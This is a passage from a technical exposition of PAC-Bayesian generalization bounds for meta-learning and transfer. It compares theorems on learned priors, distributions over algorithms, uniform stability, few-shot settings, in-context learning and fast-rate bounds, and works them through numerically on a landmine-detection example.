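All the guarantees in the table concern new data from the observed tasks. The theorem behind them, like the 2014 inequality for pooled examples, bounds the true multi-task risk but not the transfer risk.

The size of the shared part shows how far away such a limit is. If the code serves as a hyperprior, the 2,323 shared bits of the shuffled-pixel networks are a shared divergence of about 1,610 nats. In the bound for the observed tasks, the contribution of this divergence shrinks with the total number of training images, which is 60,000. For future tasks it shrinks only with the number of tasks, and with 30 tasks the environment term of the 2014 bound would be about 294.

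Zakerinia and colleagues do give guarantees for a new task, but only once its training data are available. They keep the learned basis *B* and train

$$\theta=\theta_0+B\alpha+Rw$$

on the new task, where *R* supplies some fresh random directions in case the old basis lacks something that the task needs. The basis does not depend on the new task's data, so an ordinary single-task bound applies, and only $\alpha$ and *w* count toward the description length. The shared bits cost nothing here, just as a prior learned from 29 regions costs nothing in McAllester's bound for region thirty.

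On average over ten runs, this lowered the guaranteed error for a new shuffled-pixel task from 0.604 without transfer to 0.151. For a CIFAR-10 task with the transformer, it fell from 0.700 to 0.283, and for a permuted-label task only from 0.581 to 0.497. Each guarantee applies only to the current task, regardless of where that task came from. The clearance team therefore can't use it to bound the error in the next region before data from that region arrive.

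### Shared bases in large pretrained models

Researchers now use the same construction with much larger models, mostly without a guarantee of this kind. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed the weights of more than 1,200 models, including about 500 image transformers that others had trained on unrelated data. In each layer, a few directions accounted for most of the variation between models of the same architecture.

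They then froze such directions and trained only the coefficients for new image tasks, which meant training about 10,000 parameters instead of 86 million. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 98.8% to 90.1% on a dataset of flowers. The second drop suggests that the flower task needed something outside the shared directions. Kaushik and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much of a new task's ideal predictor falls outside a learned subspace, averaged over the environment. The bound depends on unknown properties of the environment and does not cover the loss after training. They state that they make no theoretical guarantees about reuse on unseen tasks.

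A basis learned from few tasks can seriously limit performance when tasks arrive one at a time. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) presents Share, a method that updates a common basis after each task and stores only coefficients for the earlier ones. Share builds on LoRA, which adapts a frozen pretrained model by training small additional matrices. On six language tasks, Share averaged 78.7 points and used 0.29 megabytes of storage, while six separate LoRA adapters averaged 83.4 points and used 81.6 megabytes.

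Almost two thirds of that gap comes from the second task, paraphrase recognition. Share scored 68.4% on it, the same as a classifier that calls every pair in the benchmark's development set a paraphrase, while separate training scored 86.8%. When Kaushik and colleagues relaxed the rules to allow further training on data from earlier tasks, the score rose to 87.0% with the same number of trainable parameters, so the small number of coefficients did not cause the low score.

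## How the learning algorithm enters the bound

The clearance team can pass on a prototype or a subspace, but how much this helps in a new region depends on the procedure that uses it to produce a detector. In the 2014 bound, this procedure is the base learner $Q(S,P)$, which is the same for every task. Its output determines both the training loss and the private divergence, so two base learners with the same priors get different bounds.

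Suppose one base learner stays near the prior, with an average training loss of 0.15 and a private divergence of 1 nat per task. Another fits the data more closely, with a loss of 0.02 and a divergence of 6 nats. The bound includes the loss plus the divergence divided by the square root of the number of examples per task. With 100 examples per task, this sum is 0.25 for the first learner and 0.62 for the second. With 10,000 examples, if the losses and divergences do not change, the sums are 0.16 and 0.08, so the second learner has the smaller sum.

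The team cannot compute the bound for every possible base learner and keep the best. One such learner could store the 29 observed training sets, each with a good detector for its region. It would return the matching detector when given one of those sets and a useless detector otherwise. Its training loss would be low, and its detectors would do well on fresh data from the 29 regions, but it would fail in a thirtieth. The environment half of the 2014 proof excludes this learner because it requires a base learner fixed before the tasks arrive. If there are only a handful of candidates, dividing $\delta$ among them is enough. If the system learns which algorithm to use from a large family, the bound must include a penalty for that choice.

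### What a prior leaves out

A prior transfers knowledge by giving some predictors more weight than others, but many practical methods transfer a way of learning. A *hypernetwork* is a network that takes a training set as input and outputs the weights of another network. A *learned optimizer* is a trained rule for updating weights, often a recurrent network that replaces gradient descent. Other methods learn a feature extractor and train a simple classifier on its output. Pentina and Lampert handled linear features by placing each prior inside a subspace, but a deep feature extractor has no equally simple description as a prior.

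Formally, $Q(S,P)$ may depend on *P* in any way, so one could encode an optimizer's settings in the prior. But the private divergence is also measured relative to *P*, and a prior that encodes good settings need not be close to the trained predictors.

### A distribution over algorithms

In Zakerinia and colleagues' 2024 paper, the system learns the learning algorithm itself. Let $\mathcal A$ be a set of learning algorithms. Each algorithm $A \in \mathcal A$ takes a training set $S$ and returns a distribution $A(S)$ over predictors. (In the previous section, $A$ was a matrix in ridge regression.) The same set can contain neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines.

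The system fixes a *meta-prior* $\pi$ over $\mathcal A$ before seeing any task and chooses a *meta-posterior* $\rho$ afterwards. For a new task it draws an algorithm from $\rho$ and runs it. The two risks are therefore

$$\mathrm{er}(\rho)=\mathbf E_{A\sim\rho}\,\mathbf E_{(t,S_t)}\,\mathrm{er}\big(A(S_t)\big),\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\rho)=\mathbf E_{A\sim\rho}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\widehat{\mathrm{er}}\big(A(S_i)\big).$$

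Priors over predictors appear only in the bound, not in either formula. In the bound, each algorithm has its own hyperprior $\mathcal P(A)$, fixed in advance, and its own hyperposterior $\mathcal Q(A)$, chosen after seeing the data. Separate hyperpriors make sense because a distribution suited to decision trees may give no weight to linear detectors.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that, with *m* examples per task and with probability at least $1-\delta$, all meta-posteriors and all choices of hyperposteriors satisfy

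$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{er}(\rho)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\rho)&+\sqrt{\frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log\frac{4\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}\\&+\sqrt{\frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\mathbf E_{A\sim\rho}\,C(A)+\log\frac{8mn}{\delta}+1}{2mn}},\end{aligned}$$

where

$$C(A)=KL\big(\mathcal Q(A)\,\|\,\mathcal P(A)\big)+\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal Q(A)}\sum_{i=1}^nKL\big(A(S_i)\,\|\,P\big).$$

The square root on the first line, the environment term, depends on how much the observed tasks changed the choice of algorithm, and it vanishes only as the number of tasks grows. The square root on the second line, the task term, includes $KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ again because the system also used the individual examples to choose the algorithm. $C(A)$ adds the divergence of the algorithm's hyperposterior to the private divergences of its *n* outputs. The logarithms and the 1 come from the proof and matter little unless there are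 few tasks.

Suppose the team has 20 candidate procedures with equal weight and picks one after surveying 29 regions. The divergence is $\log 20$, or 3 nats, and the environment term at $\delta=0.05$ is 0.40. With only one procedure available, the environment term would be 0.32, so choosing among 20 adds less than 0.08.

### How the proof changes

The proof has the same two parts as the 2014 proof. In the part that deals with the environment, algorithms replace priors, and an ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound gives the environment term.

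The other half pools the examples of all tasks. The learner's choice is now an algorithm, a prior and *n* predictors, and the proof compares two ways of sampling them:

| | Learned distribution | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm *A* | drawn from $\rho$ | drawn from $\pi$ |
| Prior *P* | drawn from $\mathcal Q(A)$ | drawn from $\mathcal P(A)$ |
| Predictor for task *i* | drawn from $A(S_i)$ | drawn from *P* |

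The reference distribution ignores the data, so the lemma for pooled examples applies. If *K* is the divergence between the two distributions, then for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance, the gap between the true and the empirical multi-task risk is at most

$$\frac{K+\log\frac2\delta}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8mn}.$$

By the chain rule, $K=KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\mathbf E_{A\sim\rho}\,C(A)$.

Pentina and Lampert fixed one value of $\lambda$ in advance. Zakerinia and colleagues instead apply the inequality to every whole number from 1 to $4mn$, giving each an equal share of the failure probability. This increases $\log(2/\delta)$ to $\log(8mn/\delta)$ but lets them choose the best $\lambda$ after observing *K*. At that value, the two parts of the penalty are equal, and their sum is the square root in the theorem. The added 1 accounts for rounding $\lambda$ to a whole number.

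Theorem 3.2 covers the case in which all algorithms share one hyperprior. The task term then loses $KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ and becomes

$$\mathbf E_{A\sim\rho}\sqrt{\frac{C(A)+\log\frac{8mn}{\delta}+1}{2mn}}.$$

With a common hyperprior, the pooled inequality holds for every set of task posteriors at once, so it covers the outputs of every algorithm, and choosing an algorithm adds no further penalty at this level. Moving the average outside the square root can only lower the bound.

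### The hyperposterior as a measure of similarity

In the 2014 bound, the hyperposterior determines which prior a new task receives. In the 2024 bound, a new task receives only an algorithm, and the hyperposterior is used only in the analysis. Zakerinia and colleagues describe it as a measure of how similar an algorithm's outputs are across tasks. $C(A)$ is small if some hyperposterior is close to the hyperprior and produces priors that are close to all *n* outputs.

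The earlier Gaussian example, with 29 tasks of 100 examples each, shows the difference. Its task posteriors did not depend on the prior, so in the new framework they all come from one fixed algorithm that transfers nothing between tasks. The meta-posterior equals the meta-prior, and the environment term is 0.32 in every row of the next table.

| Weight vectors of the tasks | Reference for the outputs | $C(A)$ in nats | Task term |
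|---|---|---|---|
| around a common centre | fixed prior at zero | 377 | 0.26 |
| around a common centre | narrow hyperposterior at the centre | 44 | 0.10 |
| scattered around zero, equally far from it | narrow hyperposterior at zero | 405 | 0.27 |

The narrow hyperposterior lowers the bound only when the outputs resemble one another. In the 2014 bound, the same hyperposterior raised the penalty for future tasks, because its KL divergence from the hyperprior counted at the environment level. Here that divergence counts only in the task term, which divides it by $2mn$. An analyst can also choose the hyperposterior after the algorithm has run, since the theorem holds for all hyperposteriors and the choice does not affect what the algorithm does.

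Systems that do transfer a prior are a special case. Let $\mathcal A$ contain one algorithm $Q(\cdot,P)$ for each prior *P*, so that a distribution over algorithms is a distribution over priors. The meta-prior and meta-posterior are then the old hyperprior $\mathcal P$ and hyperposterior $\mathcal Q$. If the new hyperprior and hyperposterior of each algorithm both put all their weight on its own *P*, the divergence between them is zero, and the numerator of the task term becomes

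$$KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\,KL\big(Q(S_i,P)\,\|\,P\big)+\log\frac{8mn}{\delta}+1.$$

The same divergences appear in the 2014 bound, but here they are under a square root. The new framework also lets the starting point of training differ from the prior that regularizes it. Separating the two lowered test error in one of the paper's two experiments.

### Three familiar methods

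To apply the theorem to a practical method, one has to say what a single algorithm does and what the meta-posterior is a distribution over:

| Method | What one algorithm does with a training set | The meta-posterior is over |
|---|---|---|
| Learned initialization | takes a fixed number of gradient steps from given starting weights | the starting weights |
| Learned features | computes features with a given network and trains a small classifier on them | the weights of the feature network |
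| Hypernetwork | feeds the data to a given network, which outputs the predictor's weights | the weights of the hypernetwork |

The best-known example of learned initialization is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which learns starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to fit a new task. One can also combine methods, for example by learning starting weights together with a regularizer.

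The theorem applies to far more methods than its predecessors, but using it presents two practical difficulties. First, all three methods normally return a single predictor, whose divergence from a continuous prior is infinite, so the algorithm must add noise to its output for the bound to be finite. Second, learning a flexible algorithm still requires many tasks, because the meta-posterior may cover the weights of a large network. If learning the starting weights of the previous section's digit network, which has 21,840 weights, adds only a tenth of a nat per weight, $KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ is 2,184 nats, and the environment term falls below 0.5 only after about 4,400 tasks.

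Later papers have kept the meta-posterior. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* extends the framework to environments where training set size varies, and allows tasks with more data to count for more in the transfer risk. *Federated Learning with Unlabeled Clients* (2025) uses a meta-posterior over algorithms that build predictors from unlabelled data. In the landmine setting, such data would come from a region with radar readings but no labels.

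### Stability in place of a task divergence

The divergence term for each task is poorly suited to methods that learn an initialization. A learner that takes only three gradient steps has little opportunity to overfit, but the bound reflects this only if we replace the learner's output with a distribution for each task. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (Farid and Majumdar, 2021) replaces this term with uniform stability, a direct measure of how sensitive the learner is to its data.

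An algorithm has *uniform stability* $\beta$ if replacing any one training example changes the loss on any data point by at most $\beta$, averaged over the distribution of starting weights. This limits overfitting. A training example and a fresh example from the same task come from the same distribution, so exchanging them does not change any average over training sets. After the exchange, the learner has not trained on the original example, and the loss on that example has changed by at most $\beta$. Averaged over training sets, the training loss is therefore at most $\beta$ below the expected loss.

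This argument does not work for one particular training set, but the transfer risk is itself an average over training sets, so nothing more is needed. Farid and Majumdar apply a single PAC-Bayesian bound to the training losses, with each task and its training set as one observation. This limits the training loss on future tasks, and adding $\beta$ limits the expected loss. In the notation used here, for at least eight tasks,

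$$\mathrm{er}(\rho)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}+\beta,$$

where $\rho$ is the learned distribution over starting weights.

A known result gives $\beta\le 2c^2T\alpha/m$ for *T* gradient steps of size $\alpha$ on a convex, smooth loss whose slope is at most *c*, provided the steps are not too large. With $c=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $m=20$ training examples, five steps give 0.05, while 100 steps give 1, which is vacuous. Taking fewer steps lowers $\beta$ but usually leaves a higher training loss. The bound is therefore low when a few steps from the learned starting point are enough to reach a low training loss, which is what MAML is designed to achieve.

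Farid and Majumdar computed the bound on two small problems, after using held-out data to choose the prior. The first was a toy problem in which a network had to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The bound was 0.22 and the measured loss was 0.17, while Amit and Meir's bound was 1.05. The second was Mini-Wiki, which has four-way classification tasks built from Wikipedia sentences. With one example per class, the bound was 0.50 and the measured loss was 0.39, while the two competing bounds were 0.66 and 0.74. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, the bound was vacuous. Stability does not reduce the environment term, which is large for a deep network.

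### When future tasks have less data

The guarantees so far do not cover few-shot learning, where new tasks usually have far fewer examples than the observed ones, say 20 labelled points instead of 500. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove two bounds for this case in *Bridging the Gap Between Practice and PAC-Bayes Theory in Few-Shot Meta-Learning*.

Their Theorem 3 keeps the usual procedure, in which the base learner trains on all the data of each observed task. The bound then needs an additional penalty,

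$$\Delta_\lambda=\frac1\lambda\log\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal P}\,e^{\lambda\,(R_{\text{few}}(P)-R_{\text{many}}(P))},$$

where $R_{\text{few}}(P)$ and $R_{\text{many}}(P)$ are the expected losses on a new task when the base learner has few or many examples. If training on 20 points instead of 500 raises the expected loss by 0.1 for every prior, the penalty is 0.1, whatever the number of observed tasks. It also depends on the unknown environment, so the team cannot compute it. In a synthetic problem with sine curves and five examples per new task, Ding and colleagues raised the number of examples per observed task from 5 to 100. The bound got worse.

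Theorem 4 removes the penalty by changing the procedure. In each observed task, the base learner trains on a subsample $S_i'$ of the size that new tasks will have, and the system then measures the loss on the whole set $S_i$:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{er}(\mathcal Q)\le\ &\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\,\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_{S_i}\big(Q(S_i',P)\big)+\Big(\frac1\lambda+\frac1{n\beta}\Big)KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)\\&+\frac1{n\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\,KL\big(Q(S_i',P)\,\|\,P\big)+\mathrm{const}.\end{aligned}$$

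Here $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are free parameters of the proof, fixed in advance, and $\beta$ has nothing to do with stability. The team would train each old region's detector on 20 points, as it will in the new region, and use all 500 to see how good the detector is. Extra data from the observed tasks then tighten the bound. (Ding and colleagues word both theorems as holding for all base learners at once. The learner that stores the observed training sets is a counterexample, but the theorems do hold for any base learner fixed in advance.)

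Test errors on the sine curves followed the same pattern. As the data per observed task increased, methods that trained on all of it improved at first and then got worse, while methods that subsampled kept improving. The contrast was weaker on miniImageNet, with five classes and one image of each, because PACOH, which trains on all the data, also kept improving. With 80 images per observed task, PACOH reached 44.6% accuracy and the subsampling method PACMAML reached 50.1%.

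Many few-shot methods go further and split each observed task, training on one part and measuring the loss only on the other. Ding and colleagues note that Theorem 4 covers this as well, but a split permits a simpler bound. Treat a task with both of its parts as one observation, and let the loss of an algorithm be its loss on the held-out part. The mean of this loss over the environment is exactly the transfer risk, so the environment half of the proof is enough:

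$$\mathrm{er}(\rho)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_{\text{held-out}}(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The bound has no task term. If the team picks one of 20 procedures in this way, the transfer risk is at most the average held-out loss plus 0.38, and only more regions can lower the 0.38.

Farid and Majumdar also give a version of their bound for validation data, but it measures the loss on the training and validation examples together. With $v$ additional examples, their stability term shrinks from $\beta$ to $\beta m/(m+v)$, which is 25 times smaller when $m = 20$ and $v = 480$. Bounds that rely on the training loss are most useful when the observed tasks are as small as the future ones and have no extra examples for validation.

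### In-context learning as a learned algorithm

A large language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This *in-context learning* matches the definition of an algorithm *A*. The prompt is the training set, the model's computation turns it into predictions, and pretraining determines which algorithm that computation carries out. In the theory, *n* pretraining prompts, each with *m* examples, correspond to *n* observed tasks.

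Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study this for regression with squared loss. Each prompt belongs to one of several types of task, such as linear or nonlinear functions, and the environment draws the type, the function, the inputs and the noise. If the environment were known, the best prediction for a new input would be the average of the function's value over the Bayesian posterior given the prompt. The risk of any model then splits exactly:

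$$\text{risk}=\text{Bayes gap}+\text{posterior variance}.$$

The *Bayes gap* is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the best one. The *posterior variance* is the remaining uncertainty about the function after the examples in the prompt. Suppose each task is to estimate one number, drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and each example shows that number with independent noise of variance 1. After four examples the posterior variance is 1/5, and pretraining cannot lower it.

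Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives equal attention to every example. If it has *r* features and minimizes the pretraining loss, the expected gap is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$r^{-2a/d}+\frac{r}{mn}+\frac1n,$$

where *d* is the number of coordinates in an example, including its label, and *a* measures how smoothly the best prediction depends on the prompt. The term $1/n$ does not shrink with longer prompts, just like an environment term.

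They show that the part of the posterior variance due to uncertainty about the type of task disappears exponentially fast as the prompt grows. The rest is at most the best method's worst-case error on that type. They also trained an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer on synthetic tasks and measured its Bayes gap. A formula with both *mn* and *n* accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, while a formula with *n* alone accounted for 3%.

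Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, find a similar division for the softmax attention that real transformers use. In their construction, the weights store representative functions from the environment, and the model uses the prompt to locate the new task among them. They illustrate the benefit with quadratic functions of five inputs. Each function has 21 coefficients, but all the tasks lie in a hidden two-dimensional subspace. After four examples, a transformer pretrained on such tasks had a mean squared error of 0.078. Ridge regression on all 21 coefficients had an error of 0.165 after 16 examples and 0.038 after 20.

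The theorem requires very many pretraining tasks. For a two-dimensional family of tasks on five inputs, the number of tasks must grow about 720-fold to halve the part of the bound that depends on it. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) also distinguishes additional training tasks, which reduce the part of the bound due to selecting an in-context procedure, from the examples in the prompt, which are the only source of information about a new function.

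Unlike Theorem 3.1, these guarantees bound an average over all the pretraining collections the system might have received. They also involve unspecified constants and smoothness conditions that are hard to check on real data, so they give rates rather than a number for a particular model. They require a model that minimizes or nearly minimizes the pretraining loss within a specified class of transformers. Theorem 3.1 holds for any meta-posterior, however training produced it, and anyone with the observed data can compute its right-hand side.

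In exchange, the in-context theory offers a comparison with the best possible predictor. If Theorem 3.1 guarantees a loss of at most 0.3, we can't tell from that number whether a better algorithm would help or whether the new tasks have too few examples.

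## Tighter forms of the bound

In the running example of 100 tasks with 100 examples each, the 2014 theorem bounds the expected loss on a future task by 1.22, which is vacuous. Later theorems lower this bound to 0.27. They keep the two halves of the proof, one for the gap between future and observed tasks and one for the gap between fresh and training examples, but change the inequality used in each. Every value of the bound here uses a training loss of 0.02, a hyperposterior divergence of 5 nats, an average private divergence of 3 nats per task, and $\delta=0.05$.

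### A square root for each task

Pentina and Lampert had to fix the parameter $\lambda$ of their lemma in advance. At the environment level, let *K* be the divergence plus $\log(2/\delta)$. The best value of $\lambda$ is then $\sqrt{8nK}$, which would give a penalty of $\sqrt{K/2n}$, but *K* is unknown until the learner chooses a hyperposterior. Amit and Meir replaced the lemma with McAllester's bound, which comes close to this penalty for every *K* at once and adds only a logarithm.

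They also changed how the proof handles the observed tasks. Pentina and Lampert pooled the examples of all tasks. Amit and Meir apply McAllester's bound to one task at a time, with a pair $(P,h)$ of a prior and a predictor as the thing being learned. By the chain rule, the divergence for task *i* is $KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}KL(Q_i\,\|\,P)$. Each of the *n* task bounds may fail with probability $\delta/2n$ and the environment bound with probability $\delta/2$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hyperposterior satisfies

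$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{er}(\mathcal Q)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal Q)&+\sqrt{\frac{KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\log\frac{2n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}}\\&+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}KL(Q_i\,\|\,P)+\log\frac{2nm_i}{\delta}}{2(m_i-1)}}.\end{aligned}$$

In the running example, the environment term falls from 0.88 to 0.26, the task term stays at 0.32, and the total is 0.60. Almost all of the gain comes from a better choice of $\lambda$. The 2014 proof gives 0.58 when $\lambda$ is fixed in advance at $5\sqrt n$ at the environment level.

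The task term hardly improves because each task is bounded separately. All *n* tasks share one hyperposterior, but each task's bound includes its full 5 nats of divergence from the hyperprior under the square root, divided only by the number of examples in that task. The union bound over tasks also puts *n* inside the logarithm. If the number of tasks grows from 100 to 10,000 and nothing else changes, the task term rises from 0.32 to 0.36.

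### All tasks under one root

The 2024 bound of Zakerinia and colleagues (Theorem 3.1 in the previous section) pools the examples again and keeps the square root. For a system that transfers priors, the numerator of the task term is the sum of the 5 shared nats, the 300 private nats and about 15 nats from the proof. The denominator is $2nm=20{,}000$, so the task term is 0.13. Adding the environment term of 0.24 and the training loss gives a bound of 0.39.

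Because of pooling, removing the 5 shared nats would lower the 2018 task term by 0.04 but the 2024 task term by only 0.001.

Pentina and Lampert would have got 0.35 if they had fixed the ideal $\lambda$ in both halves of their proof. The 2024 bound comes within 0.04 of that without relying on a correct guess of $\lambda$.

### Comparing losses through the Bernoulli divergence

All the bounds so far rest on Hoeffding's lemma, which uses only the range of a loss. They are loose when losses are small, because such losses also vary little and the lemma does not use this. For example, if a detector makes no errors on 100 labelled points, Hoeffding's inequality at $\delta=0.05$ bounds its true error by 0.12. But a detector with true error $p$ makes no errors with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls below 0.05 once $p$ exceeds 0.03, so the same data support a bound of about 0.03.

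Fast-rate bounds measure the gap between training loss *q* and expected loss *p* with the KL divergence between two biased coins:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The proof follows the same four steps as before, with $m\,\mathrm{kl}(\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(h)\,\|\,\mathrm{er}(h))$ in the exponent instead of $\lambda\Delta(h)$. Its exponential averages at most $2\sqrt m$ over training sets, whatever the true loss of *h*. For one task this gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all posteriors,

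$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(Q)\,\|\,\mathrm{er}(Q)\big)\le\frac{KL(Q\,\|\,P)+\log\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}.$$

The bound's value is the largest expected loss that satisfies the inequality, found by numerical search. When the training loss is zero, $\mathrm{kl}(0\,\|\,p)=-\log(1-p)\ge p$, so the bound shrinks like $1/m$, up to a logarithmic factor. For larger training losses, Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)\ge2(p-q)^2$, gives the usual square-root bound, with $2m$ in the denominator under the root.

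*Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* prints the single-task inequality with $2m$ where $m$ belongs, although its own theorems use the right constant. A small example shows that the printed version is false. With $m=100$, $\delta=0.01$ and a single fixed predictor, it would guarantee a loss of at most 0.0373 if the predictor made no training errors. But a predictor whose true loss is 0.038 makes no errors on 100 training examples 2.1% of the time, about twice the 1% failure rate that the theorem allows.

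In *Fast-Rate PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning*, Guan and Lu (2022) applied this method to both halves of the proof. The $2\sqrt m$ estimate is for identical coin flips, but pooled examples come from different tasks and so have different distributions. To handle this, they used Berend and Tassa's lemma that replacing independent losses between 0 and 1 with identical coin flips of the same average never lowers the expected value of any convex function of their mean. The estimate for *nm* flips of one coin is therefore also an upper bound for the pooled examples.

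Their explicit theorem relaxes the result so that it needs no search. Let *B* be the joint divergence plus $\log(2\sqrt{nm}/\delta)$. Then

$$\mathrm{er}(\mathcal Q)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal Q)+\sqrt{\frac{KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2B\,\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal Q)}{nm}}+\frac{2B}{nm}.$$

The task term is now 0.10 and the total is 0.36. The environment term still has its slow square root because Guan and Lu relax that term with Pinsker's inequality. The two halves of the bound should each use $\delta/2$, which turns the 2s inside the logarithms into 4s and changes the result here by less than 0.01.

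Pooling matters for this relaxation too. The relaxation replaces $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ with something slightly larger than $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the number of nats per example, so it can only help when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/8. In the running example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 for the pooled tasks but 0.19 for one task alone. Amit and Meir give a similar fast-rate variant for separate tasks in their appendix, and its task term in this example is 0.47, worse than the 0.32 of their main theorem.

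Guan and Lu also prove a bound in the style of Catoni in which both penalties shrink at the fast rate. It has two constants above 1 that must be fixed in advance. Setting both to *e*, about 2.72, gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{er}(\mathcal Q)\le2.50\,\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal Q)&+1.58\,\frac{KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\log\frac2\delta}{n}\\&+2.50\,\frac{KL\big((\mathcal Q,Q^n)\,\|\,(\mathcal P,P^n)\big)+\log\frac2\delta}{nm}.\end{aligned}$$

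In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.26. The drawback is the factor multiplying the training loss, which more data does not remove. With a training loss of 0.2 instead of 0.02, this formula gives 0.72, while searching for the largest loss allowed by the two kl inequalities gives 0.55.

### Learning a good prior is easier than certifying it

The fast rates above depend on small losses. *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) shows that learning a prior can have a fast rate even when losses are large. The result bounds the *excess risk*, which is how much worse the learner does on a new task than the best predictor for that task.

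Fast rates for excess risk usually rely on *Bernstein's condition*, which requires the expected squared difference in loss between any predictor and the best one to be at most a constant times the difference in their expected losses. Comparisons with the best predictor therefore have little noise when the other predictor is nearly as good. The condition is normally an assumption about the data, but Riou and colleagues prove that it always holds at the level of priors if every task uses a particular base learner.

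That base learner returns the *Gibbs posterior*, which minimizes the training loss plus $KL(Q\,\|\,P)/(\alpha m)$ for a fixed $\alpha$. The minimum for task *i* has a closed form:

$$L_i(P)=-\frac1{\alpha m}\log\mathbf E_{h\sim P}\,e^{-\alpha m\,\widehat{\mathrm{er}}_i(h)}.$$

The expectation is linear in the prior and the negative logarithm is convex, so if two priors give different values on a task, an equal mixture of them does better than the average of their values, by an amount that grows with the square of the difference. Suppose one of them is the best prior on average over the environment. The mixture cannot beat it on average, so the other prior must be worse on average by at least a multiple of the mean squared difference. This is Bernstein's condition, with a constant of $8e\approx22$ for losses between 0 and 1.

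The cost of learning the prior therefore shrinks like $1/n$. Suppose there are *M* candidate detectors, of which only *K* are ever the best in some region. A learner that treats each region in isolation has an excess risk of order $(\log M)/m$. With a learned prior the order is

$$\frac{\log K}{m}+\frac{K\log(M/K)}{n}.$$

If one detector is best in every region, then $K=1$ and the second term is $(\log M)/n$ up to constants. The excess risk then goes to zero as the number of regions grows, even with only a few readings in each. In general, the within-task rate, $1/m$ or $1/\sqrt m$, still depends on whether Bernstein's condition holds within the tasks.

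This doesn't conflict with the slow environment terms elsewhere, because a guarantee on the loss itself is harder to get. Suppose half of all regions are so noisy that every detector errs on 40% of readings, and the other half allow perfect detection. The average over 100 regions then typically misses the true average of 0.2 by about 0.02, depending on how many noisy regions the team happened to survey. That error is the same for every prior, so it cancels when the team compares two priors, but not when it estimates how well the chosen one will do.

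The constants are also large. For a choice among 20 priors, the theorem of Riou and colleagues adds about $273/n$ to the excess risk. This term drops below the corresponding environment term of the 2024 bound only at about 12,000 tasks. Their bound holds on average over data collections and contains unknown properties of the environment, so it explains a rate but cannot serve as a certificate. It also requires exact Gibbs posteriors, and Riou and colleagues leave open when the tractable approximations used in practice would do as well.

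### Why small training sets break the fast-rate proof

Guan and Lu's proof needs training sets of equal size. When the sizes differ, the ordinary average over tasks gives an example from a small set more weight than one from a large set, so the pooled examples no longer behave like equally weighted coin flips. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* shows how badly the proof fails in this case.

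Suppose every example in every task has the same tiny probability $\mu$ of an error, and let $m_{\min}$ be the size of the smallest training set. With probability of about $\mu^{m_{\min}}$, the detector errs on every example in that set and on none elsewhere. The average training loss is then $1/n$, and $\mathrm{kl}(1/n\,\|\,\mu)$ is roughly $\frac1n\log\frac1\mu$. The proof needs a limit on the average of $e^{n\lambda\,\mathrm{kl}}$, and this single event contributes about

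$$\mu^{m_{\min}}\cdot\mu^{-\lambda}=\mu^{m_{\min}-\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $m_{\min}$, this grows without limit as $\mu$ goes to zero, so the old argument cannot give a rate better than $1/(n\,m_{\min})$. One region with ten labelled points would limit the guarantee for all the others, however many readings they had.

The new proof never forms the average before comparing. It keeps one kl term per task, weighted by the size of that task's training set, and shares a single joint divergence among them:

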